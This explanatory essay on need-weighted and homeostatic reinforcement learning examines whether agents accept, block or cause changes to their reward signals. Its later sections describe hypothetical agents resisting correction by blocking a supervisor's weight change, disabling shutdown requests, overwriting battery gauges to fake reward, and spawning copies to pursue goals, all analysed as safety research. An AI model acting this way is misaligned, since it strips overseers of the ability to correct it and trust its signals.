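Millidge and colleagues tested the model on a simulation of the salt experiment. An agent learned about a salt lever and a juice lever over 100 trials, with a weight of −1 on salt and 1 on juice. When the researchers changed the salt weight to 0.5, the salt lever immediately gained a positive value, whereas an ordinary temporal-difference agent still gave it a negative one. The researchers picked 0.5 because it matched how strongly the rats had approached the lever, so the model explains why the rats' behaviour changed direction but doesn't predict by how much.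 They also had to assume that rats are born with a separate prediction for salt and keep updating it even while every taste of salt is unpleasant.

Changing the weights can redirect an agent only towards or away from outcomes whose value it has learned separately. Suppose a supervisor wants the warehouse robot to be quiet while a night guard is asleep. No setting of the delivery and charging weights will reliably achieve this, because the robot has never learned how much noise each route makes. To add a weight for noise, an engineer would have to train a third value function.

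The successor representation, an older method, avoids this limit but needs more memory. It stores, for every place, how often the agent can expect to visit every other place. The agent can then use it to value any reward that depends on its location, including one not anticipated during training. Millidge and colleagues compared the two methods in a room of 36 squares containing three objects. Reward bases needed 108 stored numbers (36 squares times three kinds of reward), while the successor representation needed 1,296 (36 times 36). The difference grows with the size of the room.

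In that test, only one object was valuable at a time, and which one it was changed every so often. Agents using either method adapted much faster than an ordinary temporal-difference agent, which had to relearn its values after every change. But both kinds of agent still needed some retraining, probably because they had learned from limited experience and their estimates were inexact. The algebra guarantees an instant change only if the agent's separate values are correct.

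How the agent learns those values also matters. In the basic model, it keeps learning about every kind of reward, including those it doesn't currently want. Animals seem to learn less about things they don't need. For example, fish that first met a food cue while hungry later chose it more often than an equally tasty alternative they had met while full. To explain such findings, Millidge and colleagues propose a version in which the need weight also scales learning. Because the weight enters this learning rule twice, a robot with a charging weight of 0.2 would learn about charging 25 times more slowly than one with a weight of 1. With a weight of 0 it would learn nothing, and raising the weight later would make it act on whatever values it started with. An engineer who wants a redirectable agent should therefore let it learn about every outcome at full speed, whatever its current needs.

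There is some evidence that brains keep separate values for different types of reward. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in a monkey that had learned which pictures predicted juice and which predicted banana. The responses of seven neurons depended on the type of reward as well as on how much the monkey liked it. Because the data cover so few neurons from one animal, they present the result as preliminary.

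### Successor features and a choice of policies

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed much the same idea for artificial agents. They describe each step by a list of features φ, such as units delivered and units charged, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, φ·w. The successor features of an action, ψ, are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes the action and then follows its policy. The value of the action is then

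Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

The robot's stored amounts, (10, 1) for left and (2, 8) for right, are successor features, and the need weights are w. Barreto and colleagues give hunger and thirst as an example of weights that change. Another is the prices of a factory's goods, which go up and down while its production stays much the same.

The totals in ψ depend on the policy the agent followed when it learned them. Suppose a side door in the left corridor leads to a fast charger. While learning to make deliveries, the robot always drove past this door, so its stored charging total for going left is still 1. When the charging weight rises, the robot turns right for a value of 8.4 and never reaches the door. Going left and using the fast charger might have brought 4 units of delivery and 12 of charging, for a value of 12.8.

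If an agent's stored value estimates are exact, it can re-weight them for its new needs and pick the action with the highest re-weighted value at every step. By the new weights, this policy is at least as good as the old one, but it may not be the best policy for those needs.

Barreto and colleagues improve on this by storing several policies, each with its own successor features. When the weights change, the agent works out the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. If the robot had also stored a policy it learned when charging was important, that policy's entry for going left would be (4, 12). With weights of 0.2 and 1, going left would have a value of 12.8, so the robot would turn left and use the fast charger.

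They call this generalised policy improvement and prove that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every stored policy, apart from a shortfall due to estimation errors. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the agent can fall short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, errors of 0.1 could therefore lead to a shortfall of up to 20.

A second theorem compares the agent with the best possible policy for the new weights. The loss is at most

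2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance + ε)

where φ_max is the largest size the features can have in one step, and the distance is between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has stored a best policy. An agent should therefore do well if it has already solved a similar problem. But the guarantee can be very weak. Suppose the robot has stored only the best policy for weights of 1 and 0.2, and an operator changes them to 0.2 and 1. The distance is about 1.13, and the formula then allows a loss larger than the greatest possible difference between any two policies. For a change this big, the theorem promises nothing.

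Agents can still do much better than the theorem guarantees. In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms to reach a goal, passing three kinds of object that could be good or bad to pick up. The objects' rewards changed at random every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. The agent with successor features collected more than twice as much reward per task as an agent that reused its old policies in a simpler way, which collected about twice as much as an ordinary learner. These agents kept learning within each task, so the result reflects both instant revaluation and faster learning afterwards.

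Another experiment tested new weights more directly, using a deep neural network that controlled a simulated robot arm. The agent trained on only four of 12 target positions, but its performance also improved on the other eight. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so it had been learning to predict those distances throughout training. The other eight tasks put new weights on outcomes it had already learned to predict, as an operator would by adjusting a need signal.

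### Homeostatic reward

These methods explain how an agent can use need weights, but something still has to set them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the worth of an outcome from the state of the body. Homeostatic reward is the fall in drive, and they give a general formula for the drive:

d(H) = (Σ |h_i* − h_i|^m)^(1/n)

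where h_i is the current level of an internal variable and h_i* is its set point. Setting m and n both to 2 gives the straight-line distance.

Other exponents make the same outcome worth more to an agent in greater need. If m is 4 and n is 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the shortfall. Gaining two units of charge when the shortfall is 10 lowers the drive from 100 to 64, for a reward of 36. When the shortfall is 4, the same gain lowers the drive from 16 to 4, for a reward of only 12.

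Needs can also interfere with each other. Suppose the drive is measured as straight-line distance, and a robot's energy shortfall falls from 4 to 2. If it has no other needs, the reward is 2. If it is also 3 units too hot, the drive falls only from 5 to about 3.6, so the reward is about 1.4. Yoshida and colleagues note that animals show this kind of competition between needs. In an artificial agent, raising one need would make relieving the others less rewarding. With a separate weight for each need, an operator can change the value of one outcome without affecting the rest.

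Keramati and Gutkin proved that a policy earns the most discounted homeostatic reward exactly when it keeps the discounted sum of future drive as low as possible, so an agent that seeks reward also keeps its body stable. The proof requires the agent to value later rewards less. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel out and the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive. An agent whose drive went from 5 to 9 and then to 0 would earn 5, the same as one that went straight from 5 to 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour earns only 4.1, so the agent has a reason to take the direct route.

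Homeostatic reward can be connected to need weights with a little algebra. If the drive is the square of the shortfall, receiving an amount k of the missing substance gives a reward of

2(h* − h)k − k²

For small amounts the last term hardly matters, so the substance's weight is about twice the shortfall. The weight is positive when the body has too little of the substance and negative when it has too much. Millidge and colleagues suggest a similar rule for setting the weights in their own model. Such a rule would let an animal value salt the first time it ran short, because the weight depends only on the current level and the set point.

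Defining reward this way doesn't by itself make values change instantly, because the agent still has to learn them from the reward. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the learning system can take the internal state as an input, which brings back the problem of states it has never experienced. If it learns only one value for each action, it has to experience the outcome again after its needs change. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) simulated agents that learned this way. They started short of sodium and came to prefer a sodium salt to a potassium salt as they drank. When the alternative was a lithium salt, they drank both about equally, because lithium and sodium are assumed to taste the same in the model, so the agents predicted that both would meet the need equally well.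 An agent's values therefore depend on what it predicts will relieve its need, and that prediction can be wrong.

A designer could make an agent's values change instantly by combining the two ideas, so that the agent learns a separate value for each outcome and the shortfalls set the weights on those values.

### Settings the agent has never seen

Weights that follow a battery level or a bodily need vary continuously, so a deep network will keep receiving settings it wasn't trained on. Much recent research studies this problem as zero-shot reinforcement learning. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as producing a good policy as soon as someone specifies a new reward function, without further learning or planning.

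Successor features are a popular way to change an agent's values without retraining. As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, an agent can evaluate a policy for any reward that is a weighted sum of its features just by changing the weights. A network often learns these features itself, which saves an engineer from having to list every outcome that might matter, but there may then be no separate weight for charging or for noise. The operator has to express a new goal through examples of reward. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), the agent can often find the weights for a new task by simple regression, which means fitting them to these examples. The agent can pursue the goal accurately only if the learned features capture it.

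It would also help an operator if a small change in the weights always caused a small change in behaviour. A simple weighted sum doesn't guarantee this. As the robot's charging weight passes 8/7 of its delivery weight, its deliveries drop straight from 10 to 2. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) studied a way of combining objectives other than a simple weighted sum. They proved that, under certain conditions, each setting of the weights has exactly one best combination of outcomes, and that this combination changes smoothly with the weights. Their proof covers problems small enough to list every state in a table. They also built a version of the method for deep networks.

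In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) measured how well a deep network copes with new settings. Their agent moved around a 3-by-4 grid with one exit worth 1 and another worth −1. Every step carried a small penalty, and the agent sometimes slipped sideways. The best route depended on the penalty and the risk of slipping. With a high penalty, for example, the agent should head for the nearest exit even if that exit is worth −1.

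The researchers trained the network on four combinations of penalty and slipping, then tested it on 620 combinations, all but four of them new, giving it the correct weights each time. It chose the best action in 93.6% of cases on average, compared with 86.7% for an earlier kind of successor-feature network trained on the same four combinations. The earlier network could not account for slipping, because ordinary successor features assume that only the reward changes, not the effects of actions. A warehouse robot with correct weights could have the same problem if its floor became more slippery.

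These results are encouraging for settings between the ones used in training. But almost all the test settings fell within the range that the four training combinations covered, so the results provide little evidence about what would happen if an operator, a fault or the agent itself pushed a need signal well outside that range.

Nikulski and colleagues also trained a version on only one penalty, while varying the risk of slipping. Its value estimates became much less accurate as the penalty moved away from the one used in training, and its average error was the largest of the four networks they tested. Yet it still chose the best action 91.3% of the time, because errors in the estimates don't change the choice as long as the best action still has the highest estimate. An operator who checked only the agent's choices after adjusting its needs could therefore miss large errors in its value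 estimates.

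## What would an operator gain from such a signal?

An operator would gain a fast and mostly reversible way to change how much an agent cares about outcomes it has already learned to predict. But having such a signal doesn't make the agent willing to let the operator adjust it. The case for building such agents comes mainly from Beren Millidge, whose argument is based on animals.

### Simple circuits and complicated behaviour

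Millidge observes that simple circuits in the hypothalamus redirect complicated learned behaviour every day, and that animals almost never resist. Millidge concludes that some learning algorithm must exist that lets an outside system control an agent's values while the agent continues to behave competently. Engineers could therefore build agents with such an algorithm and hold the controls themselves. They could then correct a reward function that turned out to be wrong, limit how hard the agent pursues any one goal, or stop it from acting when it is very unsure what the reward should be.

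The claim about simple circuits has good support. In *The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement* (Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2017), mice learned to press a lever three times for each drop of water. When the researchers used light to switch on one group of thirst neurons, mice that had already drunk their fill pressed the lever vigorously and mostly ignored a second lever that did nothing. The neurons made the mice want water, and the mice used what they had learned to get it. An operator would want the same division of labour. It has limits, since the thirsty rats didn't favour the lever that had produced sugar water if they had never drunk it while thirsty.

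Millidge also thinks the algorithm must be simple. Insects have loops of this kind without having a cortex. And if animals could handle changing needs only by planning ahead, the rest of their learning system would keep pushing them towards what they wanted before, and evolution would probably not have kept that system. One reader disagreed, suggesting that the rats in the salt experiment imagined the taste of salt and how it would feel. Millidge answered that the result fits either explanation. Which explanation is right affects how hard such an agent would be to build.

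### Do animals really accept the control?

In a footnote, Millidge concedes that people sometimes trick their own control loops. People with bulimia vomit after eating, and ancient Romans supposedly did so to make room for more food at banquets. Millidge counts these as minor exceptions because the person bypasses the loop without trying to change the desire for food itself. But Millidge also guesses in the footnote that many people would remove the loops if they could, so that pleasure never wore off, and adds that it isn't clear whether a creature that could modify itself would still accept them.

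These concessions weaken the argument considerably. A rat can't change the signal in its own hypothalamus, so it will appear to accept control whether or not it would change the signal given the chance. Leib and colleagues gave mice that chance by stimulating their thirst neurons continuously and offering two levers, one of which paused the stimulation. The mice learned to press that lever and mostly ignored the other. Mice whose neurons didn't respond to light showed no such preference. The result was the same in all three brain areas where the researchers tested thirst neurons.

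The evidence on hunger is less clear. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) found that mice avoid having their hunger neurons activated, but the mice that Chen and colleagues studied didn't work to stop the activation. People do pay for drugs that reduce their appetite. So animals probably seem to accept hunger in large part because they can't adjust the signal directly. An AI agent that could write to its own memory might not have that limitation.

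### Does control of hunger extend to moral conduct?

The reader who warned that flexible goals are fine only while people control the agent also objected that even a close copy of the human design could be dangerous if it left something out. Humans are barely aligned with one another on average, the reader argued, and sociopaths don't seem adequately aligned even though they have the same hunger and thirst as everyone else. The reader suspected that sociopaths lack a specific social instinct that works like a reward.

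Millidge replied that mammals are exceptionally well aligned to their basic bodily needs. On this view, people are less reliable about morality and empathy because the hypothalamus has no direct drives for them. People pick up these values from their culture or extend them from more basic rewards, so the hypothalamus has weaker control over them.

If Millidge is right, the evidence from hunger and thirst covers only values that have their own drive. Hunger has sensors, a healthy range and an inborn circuit that responds when the body leaves that range, but honesty has none of these. An operator who wanted an agent to stop deceiving customers would need a separate learned value for deception, and the designers would first have to find a way to measure deception during training. Despite their disagreement, both accounts imply that designers who want dependable concern for other people should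 build in a drive for it. But neither gives evidence that an adjustable signal could control such a drive as well as it controls hunger.

### Who does the controller serve?

The claim that a suitable algorithm exists is the safest part of the argument. Animals have one, and reward bases and successor features already reproduce some of its behaviour, within the limits of what the agent has learned. Concluding that engineers would control the signal is a much bigger step.

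A rat's hypothalamus evolved with the rest of its body, and a rat short of sodium is more likely to survive if it follows the signal to look for salt. An operator's aims may differ from those of the robot being adjusted. A supervisor who turns up a delivery robot's charging weight to clear the floor for an inspection doesn't help it make deliveries, and the change is a loss by the robot's current values. We can therefore learn little from rats' obedience to their salt appetite about how a capable agent would treat such a change. A robot has no interests beyond those its designers gave it, but its current values may still count against the change.

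Even a controller that evolved to serve the animal can go wrong when circumstances change. Millidge's example is obesity. Food is now more plentiful, rich and tasty than it was when human appetite evolved, and the loop that should stop people eating often acts too late. An engineer would have to choose the set points and the strength of each need for an artificial agent, and might have to adjust them whenever its surroundings changed.

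Millidge has since come to doubt that obedience is the right aim. *Do We Want Obedience Or Alignment* (2025) grants that an obedient AI would reduce the problem of controlling machines to the older problem of controlling people. But laws and customs control people mostly because no individual is stronger than everyone else combined, and someone with sole command of a very powerful AI could be. The essay adds that the people likely to gain such command will have done so partly through ambition and a desire for power. Millidge would rather give AI systems a publicly debated set of values that would let them refuse an order but not actively fight people over it.

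Under this alternative, people dealing with the system could still veto its actions at once, and there would be a process for revising its values if they turned out to be mistaken. Millidge worries about giving a few people unchecked control, which is a bigger concern the more powerful the agent is, so a supervisor with bad aims would do only local harm with a warehouse robot.

### What could an operator correct?

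Hudson lists three main reasons for changing an AI agent's goal. The designers may have specified it badly, the agent may have learned it wrongly, or people may now want something else. A need signal is best suited to the last case. When the supervisor needs the left aisle clear for an hour, changing one number is much quicker than retraining the robot and then retraining it back.

The signal is less useful when a goal is badly specified. If the designers gave charging too little weight, an operator can raise that weight. But Hudson's example of a specification mistake is training language models for users' approval, which made them flatter people. If such a model had learned only how much approval each answer would bring, it would have no separate value for accuracy that an operator could increase.

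The signal helps least when the agent has learned the wrong thing. Suppose the robot learned its delivery value from a sensor that counted every parcel it put down, even in the wrong place. Raising the delivery weight would then make the robot leave more parcels in the wrong places. Lowering it would limit the damage, which is useful in an emergency, but the robot would still treat a misplaced parcel as a delivery.

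Reversibility is useful in itself, because an operator can try a setting, watch what happens and put it back. How fully the old behaviour returns will depend on the agent. In mice, the effect of artificial thirst ended when the stimulation stopped, but the effect of artificial hunger continued afterwards.

Millidge also hoped operators could make small corrections by smoothly blending one policy into another. This works exactly in a restricted class of problems studied by Emo Todorov, where a suitable mixture of policies is the best policy for the same mixture of rewards. A reader pointed out that blending can fail elsewhere, since a driver at a junction may want to turn left or right but never to steer halfway between them. The reader suggested that each drive should instead favour whole plans, with the agent choosing one at random and carrying it through. A small change in the weights would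 then slightly change how often the agent goes left, and each trip would still make sense.

An agent can also lose resources when its values change. A robot might buy charge at a high price when its battery is low and sell it at a low price once the battery is full. Millidge considers this a minor problem for animals, because their bodily needs change too slowly for anyone to exploit them this way very often. A signal that changes in one step removes that protection, so its speed would help anyone trying to exploit the agent as well as the operator.

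### Goals that can be satisfied

A need usually has a set point, which gives designers a separate reason to like this kind of agent. An agent with a homeostatic reward stops eating when it is full, whereas one that always gets a reward for eating would, given enough food, eat until it died. Millidge notes that this safety comes from the feedback loop, in which each success makes the next one worth less, and would remain even if one rewrote the agent's values as a single fixed function. A designer can therefore have satisfiable goals without an adjustable signal. An operator could also have an adjustable signal without satisfiable goals, by adjusting the weights on goals that have no upper limit.

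Roland Pihlakas, who works on AI safety, has made the fullest case for such goals. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes a reward of this form:

reward = −Σ w_i (target_i − actual_i)²

where w_i is the importance of goal i and Σ adds up the goals. As with the squared drive described earlier, each unit of progress is worth more when the shortfall is large, so the agent tends to work on whichever goal is furthest from its target. It can't make up for a lack of water by eating twice as much, because the extra food counts against it as well.

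Pihlakas expects such an agent to do its work and then rest. If its task is to make 100 paperclips, it makes roughly 100, and it can stay idle once its other goals are also close enough to their targets. It has no reason to pursue one goal to excess, because that would push the others away from their targets. This should limit the harm from a mistake. An agent with a badly chosen target of 100 would be wasteful, but an agent built to make as many paperclips as possible could go on causing damage indefinitely.

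Commenters on *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* raised a difficulty. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but is too lazy to build a fortress around the bin just to be slightly more certain of the number. It might still rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness. The copy would build the fortress, with almost no effort from the original. Having other goals doesn't obviously prevent this, because the AI can attend to them while the copy builds.

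Pihlakas accepted that this could happen but disputed that it would have no downside for the agent. Pihlakas argued that a properly designed agent would care about the harm its copy did to its other goals, and that its makers should hold it responsible for what the copy does. Pihlakas added that someone who orders 100 paperclips normally plans to take them away, so the agent has no reason to guard them forever. These requirements are sensible, but they depend on designing the whole agent well and don't follow from having a set point. Pihlakas calls homeostasis necessary but not sufficient.

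Another objection is to flexibility itself. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use an example from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to rank these three outcomes, two put death first and four put one of the fruits first, so most rankings favour staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for any retargetable way of making decisions, even if the agent isn't a perfect maximiser. "Retargetable" roughly means that rearranging the decision-maker's settings can switch its choice from the smaller group of outcomes to the larger one.

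Turner raised this in reply to Millidge's claim that satisfiable goals give an agent less reason to seek power. Turner argued that, in theory, the claim isn't true for every agent that aims only for "enough", but doubted that the proof applies to real systems described that way. The proof counts all possible rearrangements of the settings, while an operator would deliberately choose a few. Still, it shows that being easy to redirect does not by itself protect against power-seeking.

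Experiments will be needed to measure how much safety bounded goals provide in practice. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced a set of simple simulated worlds for testing whether agents can handle several such goals at once. Limiting reward does not guarantee that a trained agent will behave well, since Metoyer found that agents still abandoned their task when they could reset their needs.

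### Redirectable is not the same as corrigible

Pihlakas also argues that homeostatic agents are naturally corrigible. They expect their set points to change, so they have little reason to plan far ahead, and once they are satisfied they have little reason to prevent a new task. But an agent that is still far from its targets could lose a good deal from an interruption, and one that expects its targets to change might try to influence the change. Pihlakas lists both resisting and causing changes as unsolved problems, and suggests adding goals such as being agreeable and not harming the operators. Much of the agent's willingness to accept correction would then come from those added goals.

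An agent is redirectable if its behaviour changes sensibly after someone adjusts the signal. It is corrigible if it lets the right people adjust the signal and doesn't interfere with their decision. A robot that responds correctly to its dial but locks the dial away from its engineers is redirectable but not corrigible. Conversely, an ordinary robot that waits while engineers spend a week retraining it may be corrigible, although nobody can redirect it at run time. Soares and colleagues point out that rational agents have incentives to resist correction by default, and making correction more convenient doesn't remove those incentives.

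Simple rewards and penalties don't reliably remove them either. In one of Hudson's examples, an agent on its way to a target has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables these requests. If the designers penalise the agent for refusing a request, it gains by detouring to press the button. If they reward it for accepting, it gains by triggering requests on purpose. Designers have to separately build in the willingness to accept correction, whatever form the correction takes.

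Correction also depends on the person giving it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study the simple case of a person who can ask an AI system to shut down. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new window after the user has asked. They identify three conditions that together guarantee that the user won't be worse off on average:

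- **Obedience:** the system always shuts down when the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks whenever letting the system continue would be worse, on the information available, than stopping it.
- **Caution:** the system never puts the person in a position where shutting it down would itself do harm on average.

The proof is short. Let U be how well things turn out for the user, with 0 as the neutral level, and let U_stop be how well they would turn out if the system shut down. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks and an obedient system stops, so the user gets U_stop. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Therefore

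E[U] ≥ E[U_stop] ≥ 0

where caution supplies the second inequality.

A need signal provides only part of obedience. It makes the agent act on new weights once they arrive, but it doesn't ensure that they arrive or make the agent cautious. If a robot has left a heavy pallet balanced on its forks, sending it off to charge is risky, however well it responds to the signal.

Supervising a robot is harder with a need signal than with a shutdown button. The operator has to notice that something is wrong in either case, but with a need signal they also have to know the right setting. At the junction described earlier, where the two weights sum to 1, the robot turns right only when the charging weight passes about 0.53. A supervisor who raises it from 0.2 to 0.5 will see the robot still go left, and may wrongly conclude that it is ignoring the correction.

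## Would the agent protect the signal, change it or leave it alone?

An agent that foresees a change to its need signal could block the change, make it itself or do nothing. Its choice depends on whether it judges the future by the reward it will actually receive or by its present values, and on whether it foresees that those values may change. Everitt and colleagues used causal diagrams to work out what each kind of agent has reason to do. Other researchers have tried to design agents that accept a change without trying to cause one, but each design has a drawback.

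### Finding an agent's reasons in a diagram

In these diagrams, a square is a decision by the agent, a diamond is a reward it tries to collect, and a circle is anything else that matters, such as where the robot is. An arrow means that the first item can affect the second. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. Turning left affects where the warehouse robot ends up, which affects how much it delivers, so the robot has a reason to influence its position. It has no reason to try to influence the weather, because nothing it does affects the weather.

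The diagrams are better at showing that an agent has no reason to do something than at showing that it has one, because an arrow marks only a possible effect. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every situation has no reason to tamper with that function, even if it could.

Need weights affect the reward by setting what each outcome is worth. If the robot can reach the dial that adjusts them, or can influence whether the supervisor turns it, the robot has a new way to change its reward without moving a parcel or visiting a charger.

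### One change, three kinds of agent

Suppose the robot at the junction gives delivery a weight of 1 and charging a weight of 0, so going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 2. The supervisor plans to swap the weights before the robot picks a direction, which would make left worth 1 and right worth 8. The robot can block the change by switching off its radio, which reduces the value it gets by 1.

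A standard reinforcement learning agent chooses whatever brings it the most total reward. If the robot works this way and allows the change, it will go right and receive 8 for charging. If it blocks the change, it will go left and receive 10, minus 1 for blocking, which leaves 9, so it blocks. But this robot has no lasting commitment to deliveries. If going right brought 12 units of charging, it would allow the change. If the supervisor then had no plan to swap the weights, the robot would swap them itself, as long as doing so took away less than 2 units of reward.

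Designers can remove that incentive by making the agent judge the future with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues credit this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. The robot can no longer gain by switching to values that are easier to satisfy. Its response to the supervisor's change then depends on whether it foresees that its later choices will follow the new weights.

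A change-anticipating agent (Everitt and colleagues call it "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency) foresees that after the swap it will go right and deliver only 2 units, which is worth 2 by its present weights. Blocking is worth 9, so it blocks. It would give up as much as 8 in value to keep its weights, whereas the standard robot would give up at most 2. Judging by present values removes the robot's incentive to cause the change but strengthens its incentive to prevent it.

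A change-ignoring agent ("TI-ignoring") also uses its present weights, but it plans as if it will go left whatever happens to them. It leaves the signal alone because that is worth 10, while blocking is worth 9. When the swap comes, it turns right. The supervisor could correct the agent because the agent had wrongly predicted that it would go left.

| Kind of agent | Value of allowing the change | Value of blocking it | What it does |
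|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the reward it will receive | 8 | 9 | blocks |
| The same agent, if going right brought 12 units of charging | 12 | 9 | allows the change, or makes it |
| Change-anticipating | 2 | 9 | blocks |
| Change-ignoring | 10 | 9 | leaves the signal alone |

Everitt and colleagues reach matching conclusions for their grid world of rocks and diamonds, where the initial settings wrongly reward rocks. The standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds. The change-anticipating agent avoids the user, who would correct it, and collects rocks. The change-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds as intended.

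A designer may get one kind of agent without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA may produce change-anticipating agents, while Q-learning may produce change-ignoring ones. SARSA is a learning method that updates its values using the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the action that currently looks best.

This could matter for the reward bases model, in which the agent's separate values also reflect what it does later. Suppose the robot has been through many swaps and learned that it delivers little after leaving its radio on. Its delivery value for leaving the radio on will be low, so whenever delivery has all the weight, the robot will switch the radio off, even though nobody programmed it to protect its weights. An engineer could avoid this by having the robot learn its values for a fixed policy, as in the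 version of successor features that stores several policies. Those values describe what would happen if the robot kept to the policy, however its weights changed later.

### Indifference to everyone

The change-ignoring robot compares 10 with 9 no matter who is about to turn the dial, so it is as indifferent to an attacker's change as to its supervisor's. The change-anticipating robot would resist the supervisor as hard as it would resist an attacker. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

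Indifference also falls short of corrigibility, which for Soares and colleagues includes repairing or reporting broken safety measures. Suppose the dial stops working and reporting the fault would leave the robot with 1 less unit of delivery. The robot again compares 10 units with 9, so it doesn't report the fault.

### When the need is part of the world

Everitt and colleagues prove that a change-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function if the reward parameters are private, meaning that they affect the world only through the agent's own actions, and if the reward at each moment depends only on the state of the world, not on how the parameters are set at that moment. For change-anticipating agents, they also assume that the parameters carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, such an agent might change them to learn from the user's reaction.

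A supervisor's dial can come close to meeting these assumptions, but a small detail can make one of them fail. If the robot displays its weights on a screen and workers clear the aisle whenever the screen shows "charging", the weights are no longer private. The robot could then gain by changing them, even if it cared only about deliveries.

A bodily need violates the privacy assumption more thoroughly. The battery's charge determines both how much charging is worth and how far the robot can drive, so the robot has to influence it to do its job. A designer could treat the charge as part of the state of the world and give the robot a fixed reward function that depends on it. But the gauge reading is then an input to that function, so input tampering becomes possible again. Making the robot judge by its present reward function doesn't help, because tampering with the gauge leaves the function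 unchanged.

Suppose the robot receives a homeostatic reward and is 8 units short of charge. Driving to the charger carries a penalty of 1, so charging properly gives the robot a net reward of 7. Overwriting the gauge gives it 8 minus any penalty for the overwriting. Even a change-ignoring robot will overwrite the gauge if that penalty is less than 1.

Whether the robot has a reason to fake a full battery depends on how the designer defines its reward. Suppose the robot instead gets a reward for each unit of charge that a meter records, multiplied by its need weight at the time it plans. Faking a full battery would then earn it nothing, because no charge has passed through the meter. A designer can therefore reduce the problem by using one measurement to set the need weight and another to measure relief, though the robot might still tamper with the meter.

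Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less reason to fake a reading it also relies on for planning. A robot that overwrites its only gauge no longer knows how far it can drive. Giving the reward function a separate gauge removes this deterrent.

They offer two remedies. One is to base reward on the full history of the agent's actions and observations, so that a robot that has written to its own gauge can be denied reward. They show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed rule of behaviour reliably does the task, since the function could reward only agents that follow that rule. But an engineer who knew the rule could program the robot to follow it. A practical version would have to reward every acceptable way of charging without rewarding any form of cheating, which is much harder.

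Bill Hibbard proposed the other remedy, which is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on a sensor reading. A robot that has overwritten its battery gauge may still predict that it will stop halfway down the aisle. If so, it still believes its battery is low, and it gets no reward for the false reading.

This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that records 90% confidence in one possibility over another as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour.

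The agent's beliefs also have to track the need. They can track a battery's true charge because it eventually shows in how the robot moves. But some artificial needs have no physical quantity behind them. In Metoyer's grid worlds, the need to see new views is just a number that the program updates. If the agent sets that number to zero, there is no hidden true level for it to form a belief about.

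### Learning the right reward without steering the teacher

Engineers often train reward functions on people's feedback, so an agent can also interfere by influencing that feedback. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to remove the agent's incentive to do this.

In direct learning, the agent assumes that there is one intended reward function, which it can't alter, and treats everything the user provides as evidence about it. Misleading the user would be self-defeating because it would corrupt that evidence. The agent does have a reason to seek more evidence, which is usually welcome, but it might do so by interrogating the user. It will also disregard a correction it considers uninformative, and it may misjudge this if its designers gave it a poor model of how people express what they want. The correct setting of a need signal changes from day to day, so a robot that treated every setting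 as evidence about one permanent truth might discount today's instruction because it conflicts with a hundred earlier ones.

The counterfactual approach has the agent work out what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. For example, the robot could estimate how the supervisor would have set the dial if the robot had spent the morning parked beside her desk. Its real behaviour doesn't affect the answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating her. But the robot may ignore a real correction that she would not have made in the imagined case, such as turning the dial because the robot is driving dangerously, since a parked robot would have given her no reason to do so.

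An earlier paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), proposes limiting what the agent may do instead of changing what it tries to learn. The agent predicts both what reward its sensor will report and what the reward should be, given its beliefs about what people value. It may take only actions for which the two predictions agree.

Suppose a chess-playing agent doesn't yet know which positions count as wins and thinks one position has a one-in-three chance of being a win. If it rigs its sensor to report a win every time, it is certain of the report but still gives the position only a one-in-three chance. This mismatch rules out rigging the sensor, without anyone having to list it as a forbidden action.

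Everitt and Hutter prove that the permitted actions don't change what the agent expects, on average, to believe about people's values. They compare this with looking for milk, where deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether there is any inside, but seeing it should. Their analysis covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. They leave open how to make the two forecasts reliably agree whenever the sensor is working.

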